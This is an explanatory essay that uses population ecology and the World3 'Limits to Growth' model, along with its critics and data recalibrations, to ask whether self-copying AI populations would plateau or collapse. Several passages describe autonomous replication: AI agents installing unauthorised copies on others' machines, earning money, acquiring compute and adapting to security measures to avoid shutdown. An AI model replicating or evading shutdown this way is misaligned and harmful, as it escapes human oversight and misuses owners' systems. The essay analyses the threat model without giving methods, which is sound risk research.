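# Overshoot, collapse and the growth of self-replicating AI systems

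## What do overshoot, collapse and self-replication mean?

If machines, energy and data are finite, must a population of AI systems that copy themselves grow rapidly and then collapse? *The Limits to Growth*, a short 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, raised a similar question about people and factories. It reported results from World3, a computer simulation of the world's population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In the simulation's typical run, population and output grow past what the planet can support and then fall steeply. Self-copying AI seems suited to the same kind of analysis, since it would multiply like a population and need hardware like an industry.

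Finiteness guarantees that physical growth stops at some point, but it doesn't determine whether the numbers then hold steady, swing up and down or crash. Telling these cases apart takes a few ideas from ecology and from system dynamics, the modelling method behind World3.

### Growth, ceilings and delays

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage in each period. *The Limits to Growth* illustrates this with a water lily that doubles in size every day and would cover its pond in 30 days. On day 25 it covers about 3 percent of the pond, which the owner could easily ignore, and on day 29 it covers half. A pond twice as large would take only one more day to cover.

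Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. For the lily, it is one day. It equals 0.69 divided by the growth rate r, or, by the book's rule of thumb, 70 divided by the rate in percent, so money growing at 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years. In a population, r is the rate of additions minus the rate of losses. Suppose every hundred running AI systems set up ten more each day, while owners and defenders shut down three. The population grows by 7 percent a day and doubles in about ten days. If the loss rate, the share of running systems that disappear in a given time, rises from 3 to 10 percent a day, growth stops, even though the systems still set up new ones at the same rate.

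Exponential growth comes from a positive feedback loop, in which more of something produces still more of it. Interest on a bank account works this way. So does industrial capital, because some of the goods factories make are looms, lathes and steel mills, which are then used to make more goods. A negative feedback loop counteracts change, as a thermostat does. Wear has this effect on industrial capital, since the more machinery there is, the more of it wears out each year.

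A population's ceiling is the largest size that its resources can sustain. Ecologists call this the carrying capacity, or K. How long a resource can sustain a population depends on whether it is a stock or a flow. A stock is an amount that use can exhaust, such as ore, while a flow is a supply that renews itself at some rate. A small hydroelectric dam that delivers one megawatt can run a thousand one-kilowatt computers for as long as the river runs. A tank of diesel can run ten thousand of them, but only until the fuel runs out.

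Overshoot is growth past the level that the available resources can support for long. Some limits cannot be exceeded even briefly. A computer whose memory is full, for example, cannot hold another program. Overshoot therefore requires a reserve to draw down, such as a fuel tank, a fish population or a line of credit. *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* (Meadows, Randers and Meadows, 2004) gives overshoot three causes, which it treats as jointly necessary and sufficient: rapid change, a limit, and a delay or mistake in perceiving the limit and responding to it. Its example is a driver whose side of the windscreen has fogged up and who relies on a passenger to call out the red light. The car passes the stop line because the passenger's warning comes too late.

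That lateness is the response delay, the time between a population passing a limit and its growth slowing as a result. The size of the overshoot depends on how long the delay is relative to the doubling time. A population that doubles daily and keeps growing at that rate for three days past its limit reaches eight times the limit, provided it has reserves to live on. With the same delay, a population that doubles once a year exceeds its limit by less than 1 percent.

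### Four outcomes of growth against a limit

The mildest outcome is a plateau. Growth slows near the limit and then stops, so the graph looks like a stretched S. *Limits to Growth*, by the modelling-software company isee systems, gives the example of an epidemic, in which the number of recovered people rises quickly and then levels off because it cannot exceed the total population. Meadows, Randers and Meadows expect a plateau only where signals about the limit are prompt and accurate and the response is quick.

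With a delay, the population can rise past its ceiling, fall below it, and settle at the ceiling after a few shrinking swings. This is overshoot with a return to the ceiling, and it requires a fixed ceiling. *Delay, Overshoot And Oscillation*, a University of Leeds teaching page on system dynamics, treats a fixed ceiling as less common than one that changes as the population grows.

Sometimes the swings never die out. The standard example is the predator-prey model that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed independently early in the twentieth century. In his American Scientist column *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), Brian Hayes points out that two equations with four parameters are enough to make wolf and moose populations rise and fall in turn. Industries can cycle too. New England's lumber industry several times built more sawmills than the forests could supply, ran out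 of commercial timber, shut the mills, waited decades for the trees to grow back, and overbuilt again.

Collapse is a steep, lasting fall in a population or in output after a peak. A halt in growth or a small dip doesn't qualify. *Generic Structures* (Breierova, 1997), an MIT teaching paper, opens with the example of Goldfield, Arizona. Prospectors struck gold there in 1892, and for five years the district supported about 4,000 people, three saloons, a brewery and a school. Then the vein faulted, the ore got poorer and the miners left, and Goldfield is now a ghost town.

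The paper also models an oil field, which shows that a stock can cause a collapse before it runs out if it becomes too costly to use. Companies drill more wells while oil is plentiful, the pressure underground drops, and each well yields less. By the time a quarter of the oil is gone, extraction is nearly impossible without expensive pumping, so the wells close with three quarters of the oil still in the ground.

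In a collapse, unlike in milder kinds of overshoot, the damage does not repair itself. In Breierova's model of deer on limited vegetation, the herd grows, overgrazes its range and crashes much as the oil wells do. But because vegetation grows back, the herd can recover if a few deer survive the shortage, and the cycle can repeat. Goldfield could not have recovered this way, however many miners stayed, because its gold was not renewable.

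### What must exist before a copy runs

These AI systems are built on language models. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model can predict and then generate humanlike text. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares the weights to dials, and their settings hold most of what a model has learned. Some developers keep the weights on private servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run these "open-weight" models.

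A language model by itself turns input into output. It becomes an agent when developers surround it with software that lets it pursue a goal over many steps, by making plans, keeping notes, browsing the web and operating a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this software "scaffolding". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI because agents can act and directly affect the systems they connect to. This difference matters for replication because setting up another computer is one such action.

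A model's weights are a file that is easy to copy, which is a large part of why people compare AI to microbes. But a copy can't run until somebody or something combines it with the software that runs it, a machine with enough memory to hold the model, and electricity.

The number of machines that could host a copy of a model depends heavily on the model, because memory requirements vary enormously. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a large open-weight model released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. It uses only 104 billion of them at any one step, but the machine still has to store them all, as Tom's Hardware stresses. At half a byte per weight, a common compressed format, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, which requires a cluster of specialised chips. By contrast, the research group Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best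 of 6 to 12 months earlier, though it cautioned that small models often do better on benchmarks than in real use.

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, a theoretical study of AI populations, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) count active systems rather than machines or processes. Moving weights, acquiring computing power or restarting a system adds to their total only if it produces an additional active system that can help add more. A controller and its internal helpers count as one system if they act as one. A copy, in this sense, is a running AI system, with its model and software, that can itself help set up further running systems. It need not be identical to its parent, since Crawley and Tanaka also count existing AI systems that the population recruits.

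Sustaining a population of copies is much harder than making one copy. Copies disappear when their budgets run out, when they lose access to a machine, or when someone detects them and shuts them down. The population grows only while new copies are added faster than existing ones are lost. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, accordingly define autonomous replication as a system's ability to earn money to fund its operations, acquire computing resources, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt to security measures, all without human help.

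### Three kinds of expansion

"Self-replicating AI" can refer to at least three processes, which run on different timescales and meet different limits.

Unauthorised copies run on existing machines, without the owners' consent and under no one's control. Nobody has to build anything, so this expansion could in principle be the fastest. It has an external limit, the world's supply of suitable computers, which is nearly constant over a period of weeks. A copy does not use up its host the way overgrazing uses up land, because the computer is still there after the owner deletes the copy. However, the computer may become inaccessible if the owner then closes the security gap that let the copy in.

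Company-run data centres grow through investment. Firms sell the output of AI systems, use those sales to raise money, and buy chips and buildings to run more AI systems. This is the capital loop of *The Limits to Growth*, with people making the decisions at each step. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 (March 2023). That means it doubled about every year and a half over roughly three years. Epoch AI's researchers also find that demand for AI output is growing much faster than supply, so supply seems to be the constraint for now.

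AI-run industry, which does not exist yet, would make its own chips, power plants and robots, and use them to make more. It would resemble World3's economy more closely than the other two do, because it would mine materials, discard waste and need heavy equipment that takes years to build. It would also change the limit on its own growth, raising it with each power plant it built and lowering it with each rich ore deposit it emptied.

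| Expansion | Finite flows | Finite stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised copies on existing machines | Computing time and power on machines able to hold the model | Machines still open to intrusion; any funds the copies hold |
| Company-run data centres | Chip production, grid power, customers' spending | Investors' capital; human-written text for training |
| AI-run industry | Sunlight and other renewable energy; the capacity of the surroundings to absorb heat and waste | Ores and fuels |

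The sorting is rough. The stock of training data, for instance, grows slowly as people write new text. A resource's category can also depend on the timescale. Chip production is a steady flow from month to month, but in the long run it depends on minerals that can be mined only once.

### Three meanings of "bound"

To say that finite resources bound an expansion can mean three things, and arguments about AI growth often slide from one to another.

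It can mean an upper limit on the population's size. If a million machines can each hold one copy, there will be at most a million copies.

A limit can apply to how fast the population grows rather than to the level it can sustain, a distinction isee systems makes explicitly. Going from one copy to a million takes about twenty doublings, which is about twenty days if the population doubles daily and twenty months if it doubles monthly. The doubling time can't be worked out from the figure of a million machines. It depends on how long it takes to set up a copy, how often the attempt fails and how quickly copies disappear.

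It can also mean a bound on how long the peak lasts, which depends on whether the resource is a stock or a flow. A stock of fuel for 10,000 machine-days will run a thousand machines for ten days or a hundred machines for a hundred days, so a higher peak is shorter. With a steady flow of power, a population that uses no more than the flow supplies can stay at its peak for as long as new copies replace the ones it loses. At Goldfield, the ore determined how long the town lasted but had less effect on how quickly the miners arrived.

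## How does World3 produce a collapse, and how well has it held up?

In World3's standard run, the whole world declines much as Goldfield did when its one vein of ore gave out. Everyone draws on a single stock of ores and fuels. As the stock shrinks, extraction takes more capital, which brings down industry, then farming, then population. The modellers published their equations and numbers, so anyone can trace the cause of the collapse.

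World3 grew out of the work of Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had used ideas from automatic control to explain why companies hire in waves and then lay people off. Brian Hayes recounts in American Scientist that Forrester attended a 1970 meeting of the Club of Rome, an informal group looking for new approaches to social and environmental problems, and sketched a model of the world on the flight home. A working version, World2, followed within weeks. Forrester's former student Dennis Meadows and a team then built World3 for the Club.

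### Five sectors and two engines of growth

World3 has five sectors. The population sector sorts people into four age groups. The capital sector covers both factories and services such as schools and hospitals, and the agriculture sector tracks the area and fertility of farmland. The resource and pollution sectors are cruder, with one number for all the ores and fuels left in the ground and another for all long-lived pollutants, from lead to pesticides.

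Hayes translated World3 line by line into JavaScript and counted about 150 equations. Only 33 describe amounts that build up or flow, such as births adding to a population. The rest carry information between sectors. The equations use more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values, which the modellers had to take from real-world evidence or estimate.

Population and industrial capital each grow through a positive feedback loop, and several negative loops limit this growth. When food per person drops, more people die. Pollution shortens lives and spoils farmland. Families want fewer children as incomes rise, although this takes a generation or two in the model. As resources become scarcer, extracting them takes more capital.

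That last loop causes the collapse in the standard run. WorldDynamics, a software version of the model, lists the equations from the 1974 technical documentation. Two of them govern industry:

- Annual industrial output = industrial capital × (1 − share of capital used to obtain resources) × share of capital in use ÷ capital needed per unit of annual output
- Annual change in industrial capital = industrial output × share reinvested − industrial capital ÷ average lifetime of capital

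The share of industrial output reinvested in factories is whatever remains after allocations to consumer goods, services and farming. Farming receives 10 percent of industrial output when food per person matches what people want, and 20 percent when food per person is half that, so a food shortage also slows factory building.

The share of capital used to obtain resources comes from a table, reproduced in the first two columns below. The third column is a rough calculation from the two equations, with everything else held constant. It assumes that three dollars of capital produce one dollar of output a year, that capital lasts 14 years, and that industry reinvests 37 percent of its output, which is about what the documented tables leave when food and services are adequate.

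| Resource remaining | Share of capital used to obtain it | Growth of industrial capital per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 100% | 5% | +4.6% |
| 50% | 10% | +4.0% |
| 40% | 20% | +2.7% |
| 30% | 50% | −1.0% |
| 20% | 70% | −3.4% |
| 10% | 90% | −5.9% |
| 0% | 100% | −7.1% |

Using up the first 40 percent of the resource has no effect on growth. After that, the cost of extraction rises steeply, and with about a third of the resource left, new investment no longer replaces the machinery that wears out. As in Breierova's oil field, the decline begins well before the resource runs out.

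It also arrives quickly, because by then the economy is at its largest and is using resources faster than ever. The modellers estimated that 95 percent of the original resource was still in the ground in 1970, enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use. If use grows at 4 percent a year from then, the resource takes about 39 years to fall to 60 percent of the original amount and only 13 more to fall to 30 percent. Over those 13 years, the share of industrial capital needed for extraction rises from a twentieth to half. An average factory lasts longer than that, so much of the industry still operating at the end was built when extraction took far less of the capital.

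### The standard run, step by step

The standard run covers two centuries, starting in 1900. It assumes no great change in values or in how the world economy has historically worked. The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* reports that the run broadly agrees with history up to 1970. Over that period, the run's population rises from 1.6 to 3.5 billion, and its industrial output, food and services per person grow exponentially.

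After 1970 the resource falls fast because there are more people and each of them uses more as they get richer. In the model's table, a person uses about eight times as much when industrial output is $1,400 per person as when it is $200. Mines run down, prices rise, and extraction takes up more and more capital, which leaves less to invest in growth. Eventually investment falls below depreciation and the industrial base begins to shrink.

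Farming and services decline with industry, because by this time they depend on it for fertiliser, pesticides, hospital equipment and energy. Population keeps rising for a while because many people are still young enough to have children and family customs adjust slowly. The shortage gets worse as more people share less food. Population falls only when hunger and the loss of health care push up the death rate.

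World3 computes life expectancy by multiplying a normal value by separate factors for food, health services, pollution and crowding. The food factor is 1 at subsistence, which the modellers set at 230 kilograms of vegetable-equivalent food per person per year, and it falls in proportion below that. Half the subsistence diet therefore halves life expectancy, whatever the level of health services. Hayes points out that the modellers could have added the factors instead, which would give very different results in extreme conditions. They did set a minimum life expectancy of 20 years.

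### Why doubling the resource only delays the peak

The team also ran the model with twice as many resources in the ground, in case their original estimate was too low. Growth lasted a little longer, but collapse still followed.

The short delay follows from exponential growth. If a stock would last S years at today's rate of use, and use grows at rate r, the stock lasts ln(1 + rS)/r years. At 4 percent growth, a 250-year supply lasts 60 years, and a 500-year supply lasts 76. Doubling the stock adds 16 years, slightly less than the time the economy takes to double. Ten times the original stock would last 115 years.

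In the doubled-resource run, pollution stops growth before resource depletion does, because the extra years of industry release more pollutants than the environment can absorb. The crisis is sudden because the damage in the model's tables rises steeply at high pollution levels. Pollution cuts life expectancy by 1 percent at ten times the 1970 level and by only 3 percent at 20 times, but by 80 percent at 100 times. Farmland suffers at much lower levels, losing 30 percent of its fertility a year at 20 times the 1970 level. Pollution also takes about 20 years after its release to do its damage, and nature breaks it down more slowly as it builds up, so much more harm is already on its way by the time people notice any.

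Later versions of this run change more than the size of the stock. Wolfram's instructions for its version of World3 double the resource and also replace the table that sets how much capital extraction takes. With a tenth of the resource left, extraction takes 10 percent of capital instead of 90. That removes most of the mechanism behind the standard run's collapse, so something else has to end growth.

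The Meadows team then added technologies one at a time, mostly starting in 1975.

| Added to the standard run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Twice the resource | Pollution, with food shortages |
| Twice the resource, and recycling that cuts new resource use per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, and pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Food shortage, as farmland runs out |
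| The same, and twice the harvest per hectare | Pollution |
| Perfect voluntary birth control in place of the higher harvests | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
| Higher harvests and birth control together | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution at about the same time |

The fourth run shows the pattern best. Pollution control works at first, and average industrial output per person nearly reaches the 1970 American level. But industrial output soon quadruples, which cancels the fourfold cut in pollution per unit of output. At 4 percent growth, a one-time cut of that size delays the rise in pollution by about 35 years. None of these runs postpones the collapse beyond 2100.

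### The runs that hold steady

The team could avoid collapse in the model only by weakening its positive feedback loops. Holding population constant from 1975 failed because industry kept growing until it ran short of resources. Holding only capital constant also failed. When the team held population constant from 1975 and industrial capital from 1985, with no other changes, the severe overshoot disappeared, but the economy still gradually declined as resources ran short.

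The stabilised world adds recycling, pollution control, soil conservation and longer-lasting machinery, and shifts spending from goods to food and services. Population settles slightly above its level at the time. People have more than twice as much food as in 1970, live to nearly 70 on average, and have an income of about $1,800, half the American average of the day. The resource still declines, but slowly enough for technology to adjust.

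The modellers called sudden limits of this kind unrealistic, so they also tried a softer version in which families want two children and have effective birth control. That run still reached a steady state, but with a larger population and less for each person. When they started the same policies in 2000 instead of 1975, the system no longer reached a steady state. During the 25-year delay, it used roughly as many resources as it would have used in 125 years under the earlier start.

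### The critics and the modellers' replies

Economists attacked the model almost at once, and much of the dispute was about the numbers that went into it. In *World Dynamics: measurements without data* (1973), William Nordhaus argued that no relationship in World2, Forrester's earlier model, came from actual data. World3 shared the method he was criticising. Branderhorst's Harvard master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth* (2020), summarises the reply that Forrester and two colleagues made in 1974. They said they had used historical data to set the numbers, though they had not fitted the model statistically as economists would. They also argued that Nordhaus had missed the feedbacks between the equations because he judged each one separately. Branderhorst makes the same objection to Nordhaus's 1992 response to the second *Limits* book.

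The reply is stronger for some equations than for others. The curve linking income to resource use has some support from steel and copper consumption in countries at different levels of wealth. The curve linking pollution to life expectancy is described in the Club of Rome report as a best guess. The team tried several shapes for it, found that the model's general behaviour stayed the same, and kept a conservative one. This is a reasonable way to study the general shape of the model's projections, but it is a weak basis for estimating when they peak.

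Robert Solow and Carl Kaysen objected that World3 lacks prices. When something becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it, look for more, or switch to something else. Solow also expected voters to demand higher taxes on scarce resources. World3 does include rising extraction costs, in the form of extra capital. But the economists were right that scarcity never leads anyone to economise in the standard run, where resource use per person depends only on income. The modellers responded by adding the savings as assumptions. In the run with recycling, this removed resource shortages, but pollution then ended growth. Branderhorst adds that the taxes Solow expected have not appeared, and that governments still subsidise fossil fuels by an amount equal to 6.5 percent of world output. That is a fair point about governments, but it doesn't show that markets fail to respond to scarcity.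 Jørgen Randers, one of the original modellers, conceded in 2000 that fossil fuels had proved more plentiful than the standard run assumed.

The longest rebuttal, *Models of Doom* (1973) by Cole, Freeman, Jahoda and Pavitt at the University of Sussex, argued among other things that the modellers underestimated technical progress. Defenders of World3 reply that several runs assume very optimistic technology and still collapse. The outcome depends on whether progress happens once or continues. In the 1972 runs, resource use per unit of output falls to a quarter and stays there, so growth in output eventually cancels the saving. If resource use per unit kept falling faster than output grew, total use would shrink every year, and a finite stock could last forever. If the stock would last 250 years at the current rate of use, efficiency would need to outpace growth by only 0.4 percentage points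 a year. Growth theorists in the 1970s reached a similarly optimistic conclusion about continuing technical progress.

The Meadows team answered that some pollution, such as waste heat, is very hard to eliminate, and that the cost of cleaning up rises steeply as standards tighten. At one sugar-processing plant, removing all the organic waste from the water would have cost 100 times as much as removing 30 percent. In the 2004 version of World3, technology keeps adapting instead of changing once. Under the most optimistic technological assumptions, it shows a decline as the technology becomes too expensive, but no collapse. The modellers' later work therefore includes part of what Cole and colleagues asked for.

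Critics also complain that World3 lumps too much together. It treats coal, iron and diamonds as one resource, and it has no countries, so it cannot represent famine in one region and plenty in another. The modellers replied that they wanted only the general pattern, and that each resource would follow it at its own level and pace. Combining resources makes the model optimistic in that any material can perfectly replace any other, but pessimistic in that everything becomes scarce at once.

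Critics have also found that small changes to World3's numbers can noticeably change a run. Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, repeated the critics' tests in 2013 and found that the changes did not remove the overshoot and collapse. But Hayes describes World3 as "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument", partly because the team never analysed statistically how errors in their estimates would affect the results. Hayes notes that climate models have a similar structure, but are based on decades of carefully checked measurements and on physics that scientists understand far better than they understand economies.

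### Comparisons with real-world data

Turner compared the 1972 runs with real-world data in 2008, 2012 and 2014, and each time found that the standard run fitted best. Branderhorst, whose thesis Turner supervised, expected to confirm this using the 2004 version of the model and data available in 2019.

The thesis tests four runs: the standard run, doubled resources, comprehensive technology and the stabilised world. It compares them with data on ten variables: population, births, deaths, food, industrial output, services, resources, pollution, human welfare and the ecological footprint, a measure of how much of nature's productive capacity people use. Some variables were measured indirectly, for example pollution through carbon dioxide and plastics, and resources through estimates of fossil fuels and metals. Branderhorst counted a run as close if it came within 20 percent of the latest real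 value, its rate of change came within 50 percent of the real rate, and its typical error over the whole period stayed below 20 percent of the average.

Comprehensive technology was the closest fit, or tied for it, on seven variables, compared with six for doubled resources, four for the standard run and three for the stabilised world. For two variables no run was close enough. But most of the differences were small, because the four runs barely diverge before 2020, and Branderhorst warned that a few more years of data could reverse the ranking. Some of the misses are more informative. People had more food than in any of the runs, and the death rate was already rising in all four runs but not in reality.

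The author published the work in a journal the following year under the name Herrington. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) stresses that growth halts within about a decade in both of the best-fitting runs. The doubled-resource run then collapses, while the technology run declines moderately. The data could not distinguish between the two runs, so the study leaves open whether growth ends in a crash, which is the question that matters most here.

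### The 2023 recalibration

In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) adjusted the model to fit the data better, rather than asking which existing run fits best. They started from the doubled-resource run and chose 35 parameters to adjust and eight data series to fit, most of which cover the past 50 years. A program varied one parameter at a time, kept the value that gave the smallest overall error, and cycled through the parameters until the improvements became small.

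The error measure is the typical gap between model and data, divided by the average of the data. For five of the eight series, the researchers compared yearly growth rates instead of amounts because the units differed. They gave more weight to the more reliable data, so population counted twice as much as pollution or resources. The overall error was 18 percent lower than in the standard run, but the improvement was uneven.

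| Variable | Error in the standard run | Error after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| Industrial output | 0.806 | 0.474 |
| Services per person | 0.929 | 0.619 |
| Pollution | 0.675 | 0.337 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.462 | 0.343 |
| Food per person | 1.059 | 1.108 |
| Non-renewable resources | 0.703 | 0.757 |
| Human welfare | 0.089 | 0.178 |

The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses between 2024 and 2030, again because of resource depletion. Food and population peak a few years later than in the standard run, and at higher levels. Pollution peaks about 50 years later. The researchers describe the pollution peak as lower in two passages and higher in a third. The model's overall score is better because other parts of it fit the data better, but resources, whose depletion causes the collapse, fit slightly worse than before.

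Some of the new parameter values are hard to believe. The labour force becomes 102 percent of everyone aged 15 to 64. The time needed to develop land for cities and industry falls from ten years to about six months. The delay before pollution does harm rises from 20 years to more than 110, which is much of the reason pollution peaks later. The largest listed change is to the lifetime of industrial capital, from 2 years to about 15, but the starting figure looks like an error. With a two-year lifetime, half of all factories would wear out each year, and the industrial growth in the standard run could not have happened. A World3 notebook from ContextLab uses 14 years, which would make the change about 9 percent.

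The estimated size of the resource also depended on where the search began. When it began at the standard run's figure, the program's estimate ended up slightly below that figure. When it began at double that figure, the estimate ended up between the two. Nebel and colleagues acknowledge that a better combination of values may exist. The general pattern of overshoot and collapse appeared in all their tests, which shows that World3's collapse doesn't depend on one particular set of values. This is weaker evidence about the real world, because every version they tested has the same equations.

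Resilience's *Limits to Growth was right about collapse* (2025), a commentary by Andrew Curry, treats the recalibration as the latest in a line of confirmations. It describes the standard run as still a good fit in Herrington's study but doesn't mention that two other runs fitted better. *Limits to Growth Update*, on the blog netzero2050, describes a separate check by Berndt Warm, who used motor vehicle production as a stand-in for industrial output and found signs of a later and more gradual turn than in some of the World3 runs. This is weak evidence either way, because vehicles are a narrow measure of industry.

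Nebel and colleagues saw slower growth in industrial production but no turning point yet. They also cite drops in human welfare after 2019 and in education in 2021, and a rise in the death rate in 2020. The Covid-19 pandemic is an obvious explanation for much of this, and they agree that World3 cannot reproduce short-term shocks.

### Why a good fit so far cannot confirm the fall

The extraction table shows why decades of agreement with the data are little evidence for or against the collapse. Extraction takes 5 percent of capital as long as more than 60 percent of the resource remains. The original table and Wolfram's alternative differ only below that point, so both produce exactly the same history until the resource falls to 60 percent, and data from before then fit both equally well. Yet only one of them leads to a resource crisis with a third of the stock left.

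Nobody can look up how much of the non-renewable resource remains, either. An earlier recalibration by Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) started from the doubled-resource run and compared the growth parts of the model with public data. They noted that the available data cannot easily test the model's assumptions about non-renewable resources and persistent pollution. Those assumptions determine which collapse World3 produces and when.

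The course of the collapse is even less certain than its timing. The equations describe how people behaved while the economy was growing, and people would presumably change their habits, spending and politics once it began to shrink. The Meadows team said in 1972 that each run is valid only up to the point where growth ends and collapse begins, so they trusted the steep declines on the right of their graphs least. Nebel and colleagues give the same warning about their own runs.

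The team did not offer a timetable either. The turning points in their graphs come after 2000, despite a persistent myth that they predicted the world would run out of resources by 1990. They left off the vertical scales and kept the dates vague to discourage precise readings. They compared their aim to predicting that a ball thrown upwards will slow down and fall, without saying how high it will go. Hayes answers that the book is full of blunt statements about the future. The bluntest is that, without major change, growth in population and industry will certainly stop within a century, which cannot be proved wrong before 2072.

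## When does growth against a limit end in a crash instead of a plateau?

World3 has a finite stock, long delays and farmland that pollution can damage. Its about 150 equations make it hard to tell how much each contributes to the collapse. Four much smaller models separate their effects. In each model, N is the size of the population and dN/dt is its rate of change.

### A fixed ceiling and no delay

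The logistic equation is the simplest model of growth against a limit:

- dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here r is the growth rate when the population N is small, and K is the ceiling. The term in brackets is the share of the ceiling still unused. When N is tiny, this share is nearly 1, so the population grows exponentially. At half the ceiling, the growth rate is half of r, and at the ceiling growth stops.

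A population that starts below the ceiling, K, always levels off without passing it, because its growth responds immediately to its current size. The population takes 6.6 doubling times to grow from 1 percent of K to 50 percent, and another 6.6 to reach 99 percent.

### A fixed ceiling and a delay

Many populations respond late. The number of calves born this spring, for example, may depend on how crowded the pasture was last year. *Global dynamics of a novel delayed logistic equation arising from cell biology* (2019) credits the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson with adding such a delay to the logistic equation in 1948:

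- dN/dt = rN(1 − N(t − d)/K)

The response delay is d, and N(t − d) is the population size a time d ago. Growth stops only when N(t − d) reaches the ceiling K, so a population that passes K peaks exactly one delay later.

Whether it passes the ceiling depends on r times d. To see why, suppose the population is close to its ceiling, and call the gap n, as a fraction of K. The gap then changes at the rate −r × n(t − d). Trying a solution of the form e^(λt) gives the condition λ + re^(−λd) = 0, which *Consensus-Breaking Global Hopf Bifurcation in Memory-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also derives. The behaviour of the gap depends on λ:

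- If λ is a negative real number, the gap closes smoothly. Writing z for λd turns the condition into ze^z = −rd. The left side can't go below −1/e, or about −0.37, so a smooth approach requires rd to be at most 0.37.
- Above 0.37, λ is a complex number, which means that the population swings above and below the ceiling. The swings shrink as long as the real part of λ is negative.
- The real part reaches zero when rd = π/2, or about 1.57. Beyond that point the swings never die out. *Stability and Hopf Bifurcation Analysis of the Delay Logistic Equation* (2012) finds the same limit.

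These numbers are easier to use when the delay is measured in doubling times. The doubling time is 0.69/r, so rd is 0.69 times the number of doubling times in the delay.

| r × d | Delay in doubling times | What happens at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.37 | Below 0.53 | Smooth approach |
| 0.37 to 1.57 | 0.53 to 2.27 | Overshoot, then shrinking swings |
| Above 1.57 | Above 2.27 | Lasting cycles |

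Overshoot begins when the delay exceeds about half a doubling time, and it is small at first. With rd = 1, a delay of 1.4 doubling times, the first peak in a numerical solution is only about 28 percent above the ceiling, because growth is already slowing when the population reaches it. Past the threshold for lasting cycles, the swings grow quickly as rd increases. A formula in *Delayed Logistic and Rosenzweig* (2009) implies that the peak is about five times the trough at rd = 1.7. Each cycle lasts 4 to 5.4 times as long as the delay for rd up to 2.5.

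The derivation assumes a population near its ceiling, but a growing population starts far below it. In 1955, Edward Wright conjectured that the same limit applies from any starting size. According to *Relationships between the delayed chemostat and the delayed logistic equation* (2015), mathematicians had confirmed this for values of rd up to 1.5706, just below the limit of 1.5708.

A more serious caveat is that the results depend on where the delay enters. The same 2015 paper derives a different delayed logistic equation, without such cycles, from the chemostat, a vessel in which microbes live on a steady supply of nutrients. A good fit to data doesn't show which version is right. Robert May fitted Hutchinson's equation to the cycles in Alexander Nicholson's laboratory blowflies, but a later equation also explained why the flies had two bursts of reproduction in each cycle, which Hutchinson's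 did not.

Even in lasting cycles, the population grows back after every fall, so the cycles are not a collapse unless a trough is deep enough to wipe the population out.

### A stock that use exhausts

Now suppose that the population lives on a stock that nothing renews. Let S be the original size of the stock and x the share of it remaining, which starts at 1:

- dN/dt = N(ax − m)
- dx/dt = −(c/S)Nx

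When the stock is full, each member adds new members at rate a and uses an amount c of the resource per unit of time. The loss rate is m. Additions and use both fall in proportion to x, since a depleted resource is harder to find or extract. The same equations describe a simple epidemic, with x as the share of people who have not yet caught the disease.

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time:

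- dN/dx = −(S/c)(a − m/x)

Adding up these changes from a full stock and a population near zero gives the population at any level of depletion:

- N = (S/c)[a(1 − x) + m ln x]

Growth stops when additions equal losses, which happens when ax = m, or x = m/a. Substituting that value gives the peak:

- Peak ≈ (S/c)[a − m − m ln(a/m)]

With a = 1, m = 0.2 and c = 1, the population peaks when 20 percent of the stock remains. The peak population is (0.8 − 0.2 × 1.61)S, or about 0.48S, so a stock of a million units supports about 480,000 members at the peak. The population then falls towards zero, leaving 0.7 percent of the stock unused.

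The population always overshoots in these equations, even though they contain no delay, because its members respond to how much of the non-renewable stock is left and not to how fast it is disappearing. The population that such a stock can support forever is zero, so any population is above that level.

Doubling the stock S doubles the peak population but, as in World3, barely delays the peak. If we measure the population as a fraction of the stock, N/S, then S drops out of both equations and affects only the starting point. Doubling S halves the initial fraction, so the population needs one extra doubling to reach the original starting fraction, which takes 0.87 units of time in the example. From then on it follows the same course at twice the size. A stock a thousand times larger would delay the peak by only about ten doubling times.

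Even with no additions, the population can't shrink faster than the loss rate m. In the example, it doubles every 0.87 units of time at the start but takes at least 3.5 to halve. So a population whose members last a long time declines slowly, even after its resource is gone. A sudden crash requires something more, such as a loss rate that rises sharply when supplies run short.

### A ceiling that overuse lowers

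Forests, fish and pasture grow back, but only if enough of them is left. Adding regrowth to the second equation of the stock model gives:

- dx/dt = gx(1 − x) − (c/S)Nx

Here g is the resource's growth rate when it has plenty of room. Total regrowth, gSx(1 − x), is greatest when half the resource remains. With a tenth remaining, it is 36 percent of that maximum. So once less than half remains, overuse reduces how much the population can take each year without depleting the resource further.

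If g is zero, this is the stock model again. If regrowth is very fast, the resource adjusts to the population almost immediately, and the two equations reduce to the logistic equation with a ceiling of (gS/c)(1 − m/a). Between these extremes, the population can overshoot that level and swing around it before settling. *The Simple Economics of Easter Island* (Brander and Taylor, 1998) derives the condition for swings, which in these symbols is g < 4a(a − m)/m. The swings are large only when the resource grows back slowly compared with the population's growth.

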